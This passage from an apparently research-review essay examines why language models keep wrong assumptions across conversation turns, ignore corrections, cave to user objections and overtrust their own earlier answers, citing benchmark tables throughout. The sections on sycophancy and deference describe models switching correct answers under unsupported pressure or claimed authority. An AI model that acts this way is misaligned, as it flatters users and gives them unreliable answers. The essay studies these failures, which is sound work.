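A model that answered early could still try again once it had every detail, so a lack of information at the end can't explain the gap. Three of the 15 models didn't fit the pattern, scoring lower in the last fifth than in the fourth. The researchers also didn't control when a model answered, so models may have answered early more often on problems they would have found hard anyway.

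Answer length is another sign that models keep old work. Correct programs averaged 850 characters with split instructions, 27% more than the 668 with full ones. Correct database queries were 14% longer with split instructions. Laban and colleagues suggest that models kept adding to earlier attempts without removing the assumptions behind them.

Some of the loss looks more like the models neglecting earlier information. In the summarising task, the user supplied new documents in each message. After eight messages, 20% of the citations in the models' summaries were to documents from the latest message, and 8% were to documents from the second or third. An early assumption wouldn't obviously cause this pattern.

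### Repeating the requirements

If the main problem were that the details are scattered, repeating them in one place should solve it. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways. The user either listed every requirement in an extra final message or repeated all the earlier shards in each new message. The table gives average scores on the four tasks with a definite right answer.

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
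|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All shards in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Split over several messages | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Split, with a full list at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Split, with earlier shards repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Giving the full list of requirements at the end closed about half of the gap between split instructions and a single message. GPT-4o still scored only 76.6 when the list came after the earlier exchange, compared with 90.9 when the same kind of list was the whole conversation. The requirements were complete, recent and in one place in both cases, so the earlier exchange must have reduced the score.

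*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses this effect as an inequality. If *U* stands for the user's messages and *A* for the assistant's earlier replies, then on average

$$p(\text{correct}\mid U,A)<p(\text{correct}\mid U)$$

An ideal reasoner could ignore the earlier replies, so they should never reduce its accuracy. The paper cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2026) in which removing the assistant's replies while leaving the user's messages unchanged recovered much of the lost accuracy.

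### Newer models

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models on the four tasks that have a definite right answer. They also revealed the shards in a logical order, because a detail that arrives before the thing it describes could confuse a model for unrelated reasons.

| | Full instruction | Split instruction |
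|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 |

(The paper gives GPT-5.2's full-instruction average as 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.) GPT-5.2 lost more than the much older GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek's reasoning model held up better on programming, falling from 98.3 to 78.4, but fell from 94.4 to 43.6 on database queries. Neither of the newer models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the current size of the effect is uncertain. But the problem didn't disappear as models improved on single-message tasks.

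### After an explicit correction

Lin and colleagues studied a more direct case, in which the user explicitly resolves the ambiguity, for example by saying that the memo is for an engineering postmortem and not a board meeting. Such corrections are short and recent, so if a model fails to act on one, forgetting is unlikely to be the reason.

Contamination, their term for traces of the old assumption, can appear in the wording, meaning or structure of the output. Let φ(*y*, *z*) measure how well an output *y* fits a reading *z* of the request. With *z*⁻ as the rejected reading and *z*⁺ as the right one, they suggest the score

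$$C(y;z^-,z^+)=\max\bigl(0,\ \phi(y,z^-)-\phi(y,z^+)\bigr)$$

This formula can miss contamination. Suppose the revised memo scores 0.7 for fitting a postmortem and 0.3 for fitting a board meeting. The formula gives a contamination of zero, even though some boardroom style remains. Lin and colleagues also allow any other method that detects such traces, and in their experiments they had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the outputs. Their results are average scores, which can exceed 1, rather than percentages of contaminated outputs.

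The tests used 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding, along with smaller sets written by hand. To see whether an early assumption matters, Lin and colleagues gave the models the same information in different orders:

| Success rate | Everything at once | Clarification first | Ambiguous request first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 50.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 55.4% | 45.7% |

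Both models did worst when they saw the ambiguous request first and could settle on an interpretation before the clarification came. Gemini 2.5 Pro still followed the user's explicit constraints about 74% of the time in all three versions, so it seems to have applied the stated requirements equally well even when its overall result was worse.

The order effect is only indirect evidence that old assumptions persist. A bias towards recent text should help when the clarification comes last, but other effects of position could hurt. Lin and colleagues don't rule these out, and they report that contamination didn't follow the same pattern as success in every model.

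### Why code is harder to correct

When the ambiguous request came first, contamination was about twice as high in code as in writing:

| | Success rate | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 |
| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 |

Lin and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the output. An assistant can change the tone of a memo one sentence at a time, but in a program, an assumption about the data can determine what input each function takes, how the functions connect and which cases the program handles. Changing one line leaves the other code built on that assumption in place, as in the earlier example of a script that still processes a log like a spreadsheet. The success rates are weaker evidence for this explanation, because the coding tasks may have been harder.

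When Lin and colleagues compared acknowledgement with revision, planning fell between coding and writing. In planning, the models acknowledged 96.4% of corrections and changed their behaviour after 93.3%. Contamination was again highest in coding, at 0.213, compared with 0.164 in planning and 0.149 in writing. Some traces of the old reading remained even in writing, where the models usually revised their behaviour.

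These scores also suggest that contamination isn't the main cause of failure. With the ordinary conversation history, the average score was 0.177, and only 1.2% of outputs scored 2 or more. If the judge gave whole-number scores, at most 17.7% of outputs could have contained traces. But the models failed on 56.8% of the tasks, so most failures must have had another cause or involved traces that the judge missed.

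*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports a stronger association in a different setting. The researchers altered conversations so that a proposal to change a requirement comes up, and the user either rejects or adopts it. They then examined errors on tasks that models had got right in the original conversation. Across ten models, the rejected proposal appeared in 59.6% of the new errors. When the user adopted the proposal, the old requirement appeared in 31.0% of them. Both rates were higher in mathematics (67.7% and 47.9%), where a calculation may carry an old value into every later step.

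These figures are shares of errors, not of all answers, and the old content may not have caused every error in which it appeared. Still, the high rate after a rejection suggests that an idea can affect the answer just by being in the conversation, even if the user never accepted it. To undo the effects of a wrong assumption, a system also has to find where the error began, which *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) treats as a separate problem.

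### Summaries and records

A system could try to help the model by replacing the raw conversation with a cleaner account of it. Lin and colleagues compared several versions of this idea:

| | Success rate | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation history | 43.2% | 0.177 |
| Written reasoning before the answer | 44.3% | 0.182 |
| Summary of the conversation | 48.7% | 0.228 |
| Record of one current understanding | 44.6% | 0.295 |
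| List of several possible readings | not in the main comparison | 1.029 |

A summary can keep a statement but leave out how certain it was. "The user wants a memo for a review, possibly a board meeting" might become "The user wants a memo for a board meeting." In a separate analysis, 62.5% of the summaries presented an open question as settled. A record with space for only one interpretation causes the same problem, because the model must choose one even when it has no basis for choosing.

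However, only 5% of the summaries adopted the wrong reading, so this mechanism may not explain the whole increase in contamination. Summaries also gave the highest success rate in the comparison, probably because they made the requirements easier to follow, even though more traces of old assumptions remained.

Listing several readings produced by far the most contamination. The list preserved uncertainty but kept the rejected reading in the model's context, with no reliable way to remove it. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of readings from one to five, success rose from 4.7% to 19.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and fell from 22.6% to 5.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a small supplementary test, telling the model to discard its old assumptions and rebuild the answer reduced measured contamination to zero.

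A model judge can spot leftover phrases fairly easily, but it may miss an old assumption in the structure of a program. Human judges and non-Gemini models could give different results.

### A misunderstanding between user and model

Liu and colleagues argue instead that models fail in split conversations because they misunderstand what the user wants, not because they can't do the task. People leave things out and express themselves in different ways, so a model assumes they mean what an average user would mean. On this view, answering early is a reasonable response to training that rewards helpfulness and discourages evasive replies.

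They separate understanding from execution with the equation

$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_I P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C)$$

*R* is the response, *C* is the conversation and *I* is a possible user intention. The first factor describes how the model performs once the intention is clear, and the second describes how well it infers that intention. If the model always fails tasks it misunderstands, GPT-5.2's fall from 91.1% to 48.5% would mean that it understood the user in about 53% of the split conversations.

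The equation assumes that the rest of the conversation has no further effect once the user's intention is clear. Contamination would violate this assumption, because an old answer would affect the new one even when the intention is clear. Laban and colleagues came close to testing this by ending the conversation with a full list of the user's requirements. The list made the requirements as clear as in the single-message version, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower.

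Models that received the same shards in a single message reached 95.1% of their original score on this benchmark. The user had therefore supplied everything the model needed by the last message of a split conversation. This doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' further argument that better training or larger models can't close the gap because the necessary information is missing from the conversation. Their argument does hold when a user never says what kind of review the memo is for.

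Training results also count against the stronger version of their claim. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to wait during the conversation and then answer as it would have if given the complete instruction at once. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The conversations contained no more information than before, so at least part of the gap came from how the model used that information.

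As further evidence, Liu and colleagues cite a performance drop of about 60% in models of very different sizes. They seem to have reversed the figure, since Laban and colleagues' models kept about 61% of their performance and lost 39%. Individual models kept between 50.5% and 66.1%. Stronger models were affected too, but a shared tendency to build on old answers could explain the similar losses just as well as a shared picture of the average user.

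Their remedy doesn't settle the question either, because its results fit both explanations. A second model, the mediator, rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. This raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6% and DeepSeek's from 60.8% to 81.9%. The rewriting clarifies the user's intention, but it also keeps the assistant's old answers out of the assistant's input. One of the rules the system developed for the mediator is to use details from the user and ignore the AI's responses.

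Liu and colleagues are more convincing about how the wrong assumption gets into the conversation. The simulated user responds to a bad answer by adding another detail rather than objecting, and a model could easily take this as approval. Under another of the mediator's rules, a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution doesn't count as satisfied with it. The benchmark can't test their claim about individual habits, though, because one model played every user.

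Both explanations can be partly right, since a misunderstanding can lead to the first wrong answer, which can then make the next one worse. Under both, forgetting isn't the main problem. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a memory tool that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation, its average score rose only from 53.6% to 56.5%.

### Understanding that someone has taken something back

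A model might also keep a wrong assumption because it doesn't recognise a correction, especially when the user only hints at one. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested this with implicatures, which are things a remark suggests without stating. Suppose Bo offers to help, and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. She implies that Bo could buy them. If she adds that Cai must have got around to it by now, she cancels that suggestion without denying it.

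The researchers collected 271 such cases and asked models whether the suggested interpretation was true, before and after the cancelling remark. A model passed if it rated the interpretation more likely true than false before the remark and gave it a lower probability afterward, even if the drop was only from 90% to 89%. For comparison, five participants per set of cases rated how likely each interpretation was.

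| Share of cases passed | "Some, but not all" | News articles | Invented dialogue | Recorded dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

People did better than the models in every column, and the gap was widest in recorded telephone conversations. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues name Qwen 3 32B with reasoning as the best model, but the much smaller Gemma 3 4B beat it on these conversations. That group had only 50 cases, so small differences between models mean little.

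A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model failed to abandon an interpretation, because it may never have adopted it. The published rates for recorded dialogue make it possible to separate the two:

| Recorded dialogue, 50 cases | Adopted the interpretation | Then lowered its probability |
|---|---|---|
| People | 39 | 36 |
| Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning | 21 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 22 | 17 |
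| Gemma 3 4B | 35 | 27 |

Qwen's main problem was missing the original suggestion. Once it had adopted an interpretation, it almost always became less confident in it after the cancelling remark. GPT-5.4 did so in 17 of 22 cases, but the test may have missed some drops in its confidence. The researchers read Qwen's probabilities directly but estimated GPT-5.4's from ten sampled answers. If GPT-5.4 answered "true" all ten times both before and after the remark, a small drop wouldn't show.

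The models were judging other people's remarks here, so they had no earlier work of their own to undo. Qwen's results suggest that a model can recognise a subtle withdrawal, but they don't show that it would rebuild a program after one. Models recognised withdrawals more often when they were explicit, but even then, most scores outside the "some, but not all" cases were below perfect.

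## When a user disagrees, do models weigh the evidence or give in?

Models sometimes weigh the evidence and sometimes give in. They can drop a good answer just because someone mentions another one, but they can also keep an answer just because it is their own. A change of answer may therefore be sound revision or caving, which means changing an answer because the user objects, without evidence that warrants the change. To tell the two apart, researchers need a standard for how much an objection should count.

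### How much an objection should count

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The model says A, and the user replies that it is B. Users like this one say B 70% of the time when B is true and 30% of the time when A is true. If the model gave A a probability of *p* before the objection, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A\mid \text{user says }B)=\frac{0.3\,p}{0.3\,p+0.7\,(1-p)}$$

A model that was 80% sure of A should lower its confidence to 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, and keep its answer. A model that was 60% sure should lower its confidence to 0.18/0.46, or about 39%, and switch to B. The model should switch only if it was less than 70% sure of A, because the user is right 70% of the time.

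The bare objection counts as evidence here only because this user is right more often than not. If the user were right half the time, "No, it's B" shouldn't change the model's confidence. Repeating the objection shouldn't change it further either, because the evidence is the same. If a model treated five repetitions as five independent opinions, its confidence would fall from 80% to about 5%.

Suppose both models wrote "The answer is A" without a hedge, and both switch after the objection. The model that was 80% sure has given in, and the one that was 60% sure has revised correctly, but the two conversations look the same. If both keep A, the less certain model is being too stubborn, but readers can't tell that from the text either. When models don't express their doubt, readers therefore can't tell which model responded correctly to the objection.

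### The pull of a visible answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models with this standard. A model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice supposedly from another model, along with that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and the researchers replaced it with "xx" in the other half. They measured the model's confidence from its token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy.

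Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. The difference is clearest when the advice disagreed:

| Share of answers changed | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Advice disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| No advice | about 12% | 0% |
| Advice agrees | almost 0% | 0% |

(The 12% follows from the other figures.) Seeing its own answer gave the model no new information about the city but raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points.

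The model also gave disagreement too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule required, while supporting advice moved it only 1.10 times as far. Kumaran and colleagues also found the level of confidence below which the model usually switched. On a question with two options, that level should equal the accuracy of the advice:

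| Stated accuracy of opposing advice | Should switch below | Usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The model usually changed an answer it held with 70% confidence after receiving advice that was right 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss.

In an ordinary chat, the model can see its earlier answer, so its overreaction to disagreement is partly cancelled by its bias toward that answer. After opposing advice, the model's final confidence in its first answer was on average 0.30 too low when that answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible. Someone who tested only with the answer visible would find the model slightly overconfident and miss how strongly it reacts to disagreement.

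The boost depended on whether the visible answer was presented as Gemma's own. When the researchers credited it to another model, Gemma switched 33.2% of the time, about the same as the 31.3% when the answer was hidden. This resembles the earlier finding that models correct errors in other people's text but leave the same errors in their own. Gemma didn't simply copy the answer shown as its own, though. When the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one in a very easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, Gemma switched 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own correct one.

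GPT-4o, o1-preview and a larger Gemma 3 model also kept their answers more often when they could see them. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may make models defer too much to opposing advice, but they didn't test any models without RLHF.

### Doubt makes models easier to sway

Researchers usually call excessive agreement with a user sycophancy and blame preference tuning for it. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that some of it comes from the model's uncertainty about the answer. They gave seven tuned models ten-option questions on medicine, economics and business, and sampled 100 answers to each question (50 for GPT-5.4). They counted a model as certain about a question if it chose the same option every time.

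Next, the models answered a version with only four options. A second message added a new option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to choose between that option and its first answer. In the main experiment, the message didn't claim that the new option was right. The table shows how often models switched to it.

| | GPT-5.4, certain | GPT-5.4, uncertain | Average of seven models, certain | Average, uncertain |
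|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Models usually switched more often when they were uncertain, which is the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but the size of the effect varied widely: Llama 3.3 70B's switching rate on economics questions rose with uncertainty from 7.0% to 77.2%, while Olmo 3.1 32B's rate on business questions hardly changed (4.9% and 4.6%).

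Uncertainty accounts for less of the switching than the paper's title might suggest. Leaving out the uncertain questions lowers the average switching rate by only two to three percentage points in each subject, because most models were certain most of the time. The published rates imply that about 70% of GPT-5.4's switches in economics, and about 40% in business, were on questions it had answered the same way in every sample.

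Guo and colleagues call this kind of switching "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to tuning. But identical samples don't prove that a model has no doubt. As the earlier calculation showed, training with a reward can turn a 70% preference into a 99% one, and nearly all the samples will then agree. The model may therefore have had good reason to abandon some of the answers that seemed certain. The researchers also acknowledge that they would need to compare base and tuned models to measure the effect of tuning.

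These results seem to conflict with Yang and Jia's finding that uncertainty hardly predicts whether a model retracts a wrong answer. This is probably because the tasks differ. Yang and Jia's models had to reject their own answer unprompted, while these models were given an alternative and told to choose. Uncertainty may make a model easier to sway without making it more likely to retract an answer on its own.

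### Who objects, and how

In further tests, Guo and colleagues varied the strength of the suggestion. Models were more likely to switch to an option they had found plausible. They also generally switched more often when the user claimed to believe in the option, and more often still when an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had supposedly suggested it.

Greater deference to experts isn't necessarily a mistake. If a panel that is right 95% of the time disagrees with a model, even a model that was 90% sure of its answer should lower its confidence to about 32% and switch. But the model has only the user's word that the panel exists. In this experiment the panel always endorsed a wrong answer, so trusting it could never improve the model's answer.

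Tone can sway a model even when it adds no evidence. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) phrased false facts, such as London being the capital of France, in 19 different ways and tested whether 18 models then accepted them. Commands ("Remember that..."), formal wording, emotional appeals and claims of authority were especially persuasive. Weak statements ("might be") and reports of what someone else believes were less persuasive. It is reasonable to trust "might be" less than "definitely is", but an emotional appeal gives no extra reason to believe that London is the capital of France.

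Larger models accepted the false statements less often than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models accepted them less often than base models. This is evidence against the idea that tuning for chat makes models more compliant in general. However, the false statement came before the question, so the models had no earlier answer to keep or change. Tuning could make a model better at rejecting false premises but worse at keeping a correct answer when a user objects. Du and colleagues didn't test how models respond to objections, and Guo and colleagues didn't include base models.

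### Ten rounds of argument

A longer exchange gives the other side more chances to change a model's position. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to take a position, complete a task, and then state their position again. In some tasks, another model argued with them about moral dilemmas or about whether to comply with a potentially unsafe request. In others, the models read long political texts or researched political figures on their own. The researchers also checked whether the models' behaviour changed by giving them a choice of actions or software tools that implied a position.

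| Share of cases that changed | GPT-5: stated position | GPT-5: behaviour | Claude 4 Sonnet: stated position | Claude 4 Sonnet: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| One-sided persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

GPT-5's stated position changed in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, its agreement moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original side. Its views were much more stable after reading or research, but those tasks used political questions, so the type of question may explain part of the difference.

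Models' stated positions and behaviour didn't always change together. In debate, Claude's behaviour changed more often than its stated position, while GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. In the one-sided persuasion tests, stated positions shifted mostly in the early rounds, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation continued. A user who checks only a model's stated position could miss a change in its behaviour.

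Most of these cases have no agreed right answer, so the study can't distinguish giving in from responding reasonably to a good argument. It measures how easily the models change position, which is still useful because the opposing model had instructions to argue its side whether or not it had the better case. If a model can change sides in most conversations, its final position depends heavily on whom it talked to.

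### Early and late evidence

The order in which independent pieces of evidence arrive shouldn't affect the final probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece, and the product is the same in any order. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested this with a four-button game. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red or green equally often. The player presses a button in each of 2 to 15 rounds, then says which button favours red.

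A red result multiplies the evidence for a button by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a green result multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In one published game, button C had given five reds and one green after ten rounds, and button A had given one red. C's probability was then about 62%. In the eleventh round C gave another green, which lowered its probability to 24% and put A ahead with 58%. A was still ahead at the end, by 44% to 29%.

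OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b played this game at two levels of reasoning effort. At low effort, it chose C and mentioned only that C had shown red twice. At high effort, it listed every result and chose A, because three of A's four results were red, compared with five of C's seven. Comparing these shares made the model use the late evidence, though it isn't the same as applying Bayes' rule.

To describe such patterns, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a memory parameter β to each model's choices. After *t* rounds, the evidence from round *u* has the weight

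$$w_{t,u}=\begin{cases}e^{-\beta(t-u)} & \beta>0\\ 1 & \beta=0\\ e^{\beta(u-1)} & \beta<0\end{cases}$$

A positive β means that recent evidence counts more, and a negative β means that early evidence does. With β = 0.2, the first result counts only 6% as much as the fifteenth, and with β = −0.2 the reverse is true.

The models that played best had β values near zero, while weaker models were often far from zero in either direction. More reasoning usually moved β towards zero. Across eight models, more reasoning cut losses from poor final decisions by 10.9 percentage points and losses from pressing uninformative buttons by 3.0 points. β is hard to estimate for models that choose almost at random, and neither model size nor type of training explained much of its variation.

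Other studies of sequential evidence disagree about whether models are too stubborn or too changeable:

- In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), every model overreacted to new data, whatever the prompt. The first update seemed to overwrite most of what the model had initially expected, and the paper explicitly rules out entrenchment.
- *AutoDiscovery* (2025) gave GPT-4o 25 facts for and 25 against the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan. The model's belief fell from 0.96 to 0.51, as if it had started with no opinion, whereas a formal calculation that kept its prior gave 0.74. This was a single example.
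- In the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), conviction rates dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Telling models to follow Bayes' rule didn't remove such deviations.
- *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates became smaller and less Bayesian as a game went on.

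Much of the conflict between these findings seems to come from differences between the tasks. In the biochemical study, the model started from general expectations, which it could easily abandon for new data. In the latitude experiment, the model started from an answer shown to it as its own. Gemma overreacted to opposing advice whether that answer was visible or hidden, but it resisted changing the answer much more when it was visible. A model can therefore give too much weight to new evidence and still resist changing its earlier answer.

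A preference for text in the conversation over knowledge from training can't fully explain this. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with invented cities whose latitudes all appeared in the prompt. Gemma still switched answers only 17.2% of the time when its first answer was visible, compared with 33.2% when it was hidden.

The model and its settings matter too. gpt-oss-20b ignored late evidence at low reasoning effort and used it at high effort. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, among models without chat tuning, larger and more capable ones update more consistently with Bayes' rule. This makes it less likely that large models fail because they lack a general ability to combine evidence, though it doesn't show how tuning affects that ability.

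### Politeness and deference

A polite reply can look like giving in even when the model hasn't changed its judgement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes receptiveness, which means showing that one has considered the other person's view, from deference, which means adopting it. If a user likes a poem that a model would otherwise judge to be bad, the model can be receptive without deferring by saying "I can see why you like it, but I think it has serious flaws." If it says "I like the poem", it adopts the user's view without showing much consideration of it.

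Common tests of social sycophancy, which look for validation, indirectness and excessive positivity, tend to confuse receptive wording with sycophancy. Researchers took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing comments that said they had. A model rewrote the comments to sound more receptive and kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, but the rewrites scored as much more sycophantic. In an experiment with 200 people, participants rated such rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also expected the person asking to be more likely to listen.

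Hedging helps make a reply sound receptive. "I may be missing something, but I think you were in the wrong" could express real doubt or just politeness. Adding hedges to a model's replies could therefore make disagreement easier to accept without helping the user tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

To measure deference itself, Isley and colleagues gave models the same conflict twice, once from the user's point of view and once as a neutral account by a third person. A score of 0.5 means a model was equally lenient towards the user in both versions, and a higher score means it was more lenient when the user told the story. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

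Telling a model to be more receptive also made it more deferential. Claude's deference score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models instead wrote a reply first and then revised only its tone, they became much more receptive, but their deference scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50. The experiment varied who told the story, but the user never objected to an earlier answer, so it can't show whether revising only the tone would stop models from giving in when a user disagrees.

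## Does suppressed uncertainty cause the failure to revise?

Tuned models tend to sound surer than they should, and they often keep relying on wrong answers and assumptions. It is tempting to conclude that the first problem causes the second. The argument has four steps:

1. Tuning makes a model leave out hedges.
2. The model's unhedged statements become part of its context.
3. The model treats these statements as settled when it computes later tokens.
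4. It therefore keeps relying on them even when it has reason to stop.

There is good evidence for the first step, at least in older models, and the second is how chat models work. The other two steps are much less certain, and so is the idea that a hedge would have made a difference.

### Writing like an expert

The online essay *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* gives one version of the argument, using the example of a document in which a Princeton physicist names the best simulation method in an obscure field. A reader who has never heard of the method can still infer that the claim is probably true, and that the physicist won't write a page later that they have just checked Wikipedia and found the method out of date.

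Pretraining rewards a model for treating earlier text as evidence, because people who write documents often have information that the model lacks. But a model's own output contains no outside information, so if the model makes up a fact and then treats it as evidence, its confidence increases without justification.

Suppose a model gives answer P a probability of 60% and answer Q 40%, and then writes P. If the statement had come from an expert who is right 95% of the time, Bayes' rule would raise the probability of P to

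$$\frac{0.6\times0.95}{0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.05}\approx 0.97$$

If a statement has a 60% probability of being true, seeing it asserted by an author who is right 70% of the time would raise that probability to 78%. But the model wrote the statement itself, so the probability should stay at 60%.

The essay argues that tuning makes this mistake worse because it teaches the model to write like an ideal expert on whatever the user asks. In the example, this would move the model from 78% towards 97%. An ideal expert also never needs to write "whoops, I was wrong", so the model rarely writes it. Training against this habit is hard because an annotator who writes "I don't know" on the model's behalf has to know which facts the model lacks, whereas writing an ordinary answer only requires knowing the truth.

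The essay reports no experiments. Its argument differs from the four steps above because, if tuning teaches a model to imitate an expert, that imitation could explain both the missing hedges and the missing corrections, without one causing the other. Adding a hedge would then help only if it made the imagined author seem less reliable. A comment under the essay points out that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 stops and backtracks when it is about to state a fact it hasn't yet worked out, which suggests that training can also teach the opposite habit.

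### Sure of the next word but not of the answer

More specifically, Phan (2026) proposes in *Uncertainty Collapse in Post-Trained Language Models* that each word a model writes makes it surer of what to write next by narrowing the possible continuations. For example, a model that has begun an answer with "The study was published in 2019 and found" is no longer choosing between describing a study and saying that it doesn't know of one, although it has learned nothing about whether the study exists.

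Phan, an independent researcher, proposes to detect this by comparing semantic entropy with token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token *v*, given the text so far:

$$H_t=-\sum_v P(v\mid x_{<t})\log P(v\mid x_{<t})$$

Suppose a model is about to make up the year of the study and gives each of four years a probability of 25%, for a token entropy of 1.39. Once it has written "2019", it may give the obvious next word a probability of 97% and one alternative 3%, for a token entropy of 0.13. But if someone asks the question again, the model is still equally likely to give any of the four years, so the semantic entropy of its answers remains 1.39.

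| | Token entropy during the claim | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | Low | Low |
| It makes up a different answer each time | Rises, then falls sharply | High |
| It repeats a misconception it has learned | Low | Low |

Phan's prediction applies only to the middle row. Phan hypothesises that tuning makes the process hard to reverse, not that tuning creates it. Researchers had already described the process as a "snowball effect" in language models generally. A base model may drift back to a wide spread of options after a bad start, because nothing in its training penalises that. A tuned model has learned that uncertain text earns less reward, so it continues the way it started.

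Phan describes the core predictions as untested, and the related evidence is mixed. Phan cites a debate experiment by Prasad and Nguyen (2025) in which models' confidence rose from 72.9% to 83.3% over the rounds. Even when the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, confidence rose to 57.1%. The rise looks like growing commitment, but the experiment doesn't show that tuning caused it. Phan also cites the four-button game of Guiomar and colleagues, in which some models gave early evidence too much weight, but the type of training explained little of the variation between models.

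The predicted pattern also has a problem, because tuning with a simple reward should push a model towards the same answer every time, which would reduce semantic entropy as well as token entropy. Tomani and colleagues did find fewer distinct meanings in Llama 2's answers after tuning. A tuned model that settles on one wrong answer would therefore fall into the bottom row of the table, and Phan's test wouldn't detect it.

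### Who gave the answer

The most direct evidence concerns the third step, in which the model gives too much weight to its own earlier text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests whether tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. It covers two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, ranging from 4 to 70 billion parameters.

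The main test used multiple-choice exam questions with four options. The researchers put one option into the conversation as the answer, either in the assistant's message or in the user's, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They did this for each option, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. They measured confidence as the probability of the token "true" when they asked whether the answer was right, as a stated percentage, and as a choice from seven labels ranging from "very low" to "very high".

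The table shows how much higher confidence was, in percentage points, when the answer appeared in the assistant's message.

| | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, exam questions | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| The same questions without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| School mathematics | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Common misconceptions | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
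| GPT-5.2, exam questions | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

On the exam questions, the effect ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model's stated percentages to 46.1 points for the larger Qwen model's labels. Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between about 135% and 243% in the user's message, depending on the measure, and between 198% and 315% in the assistant's message.

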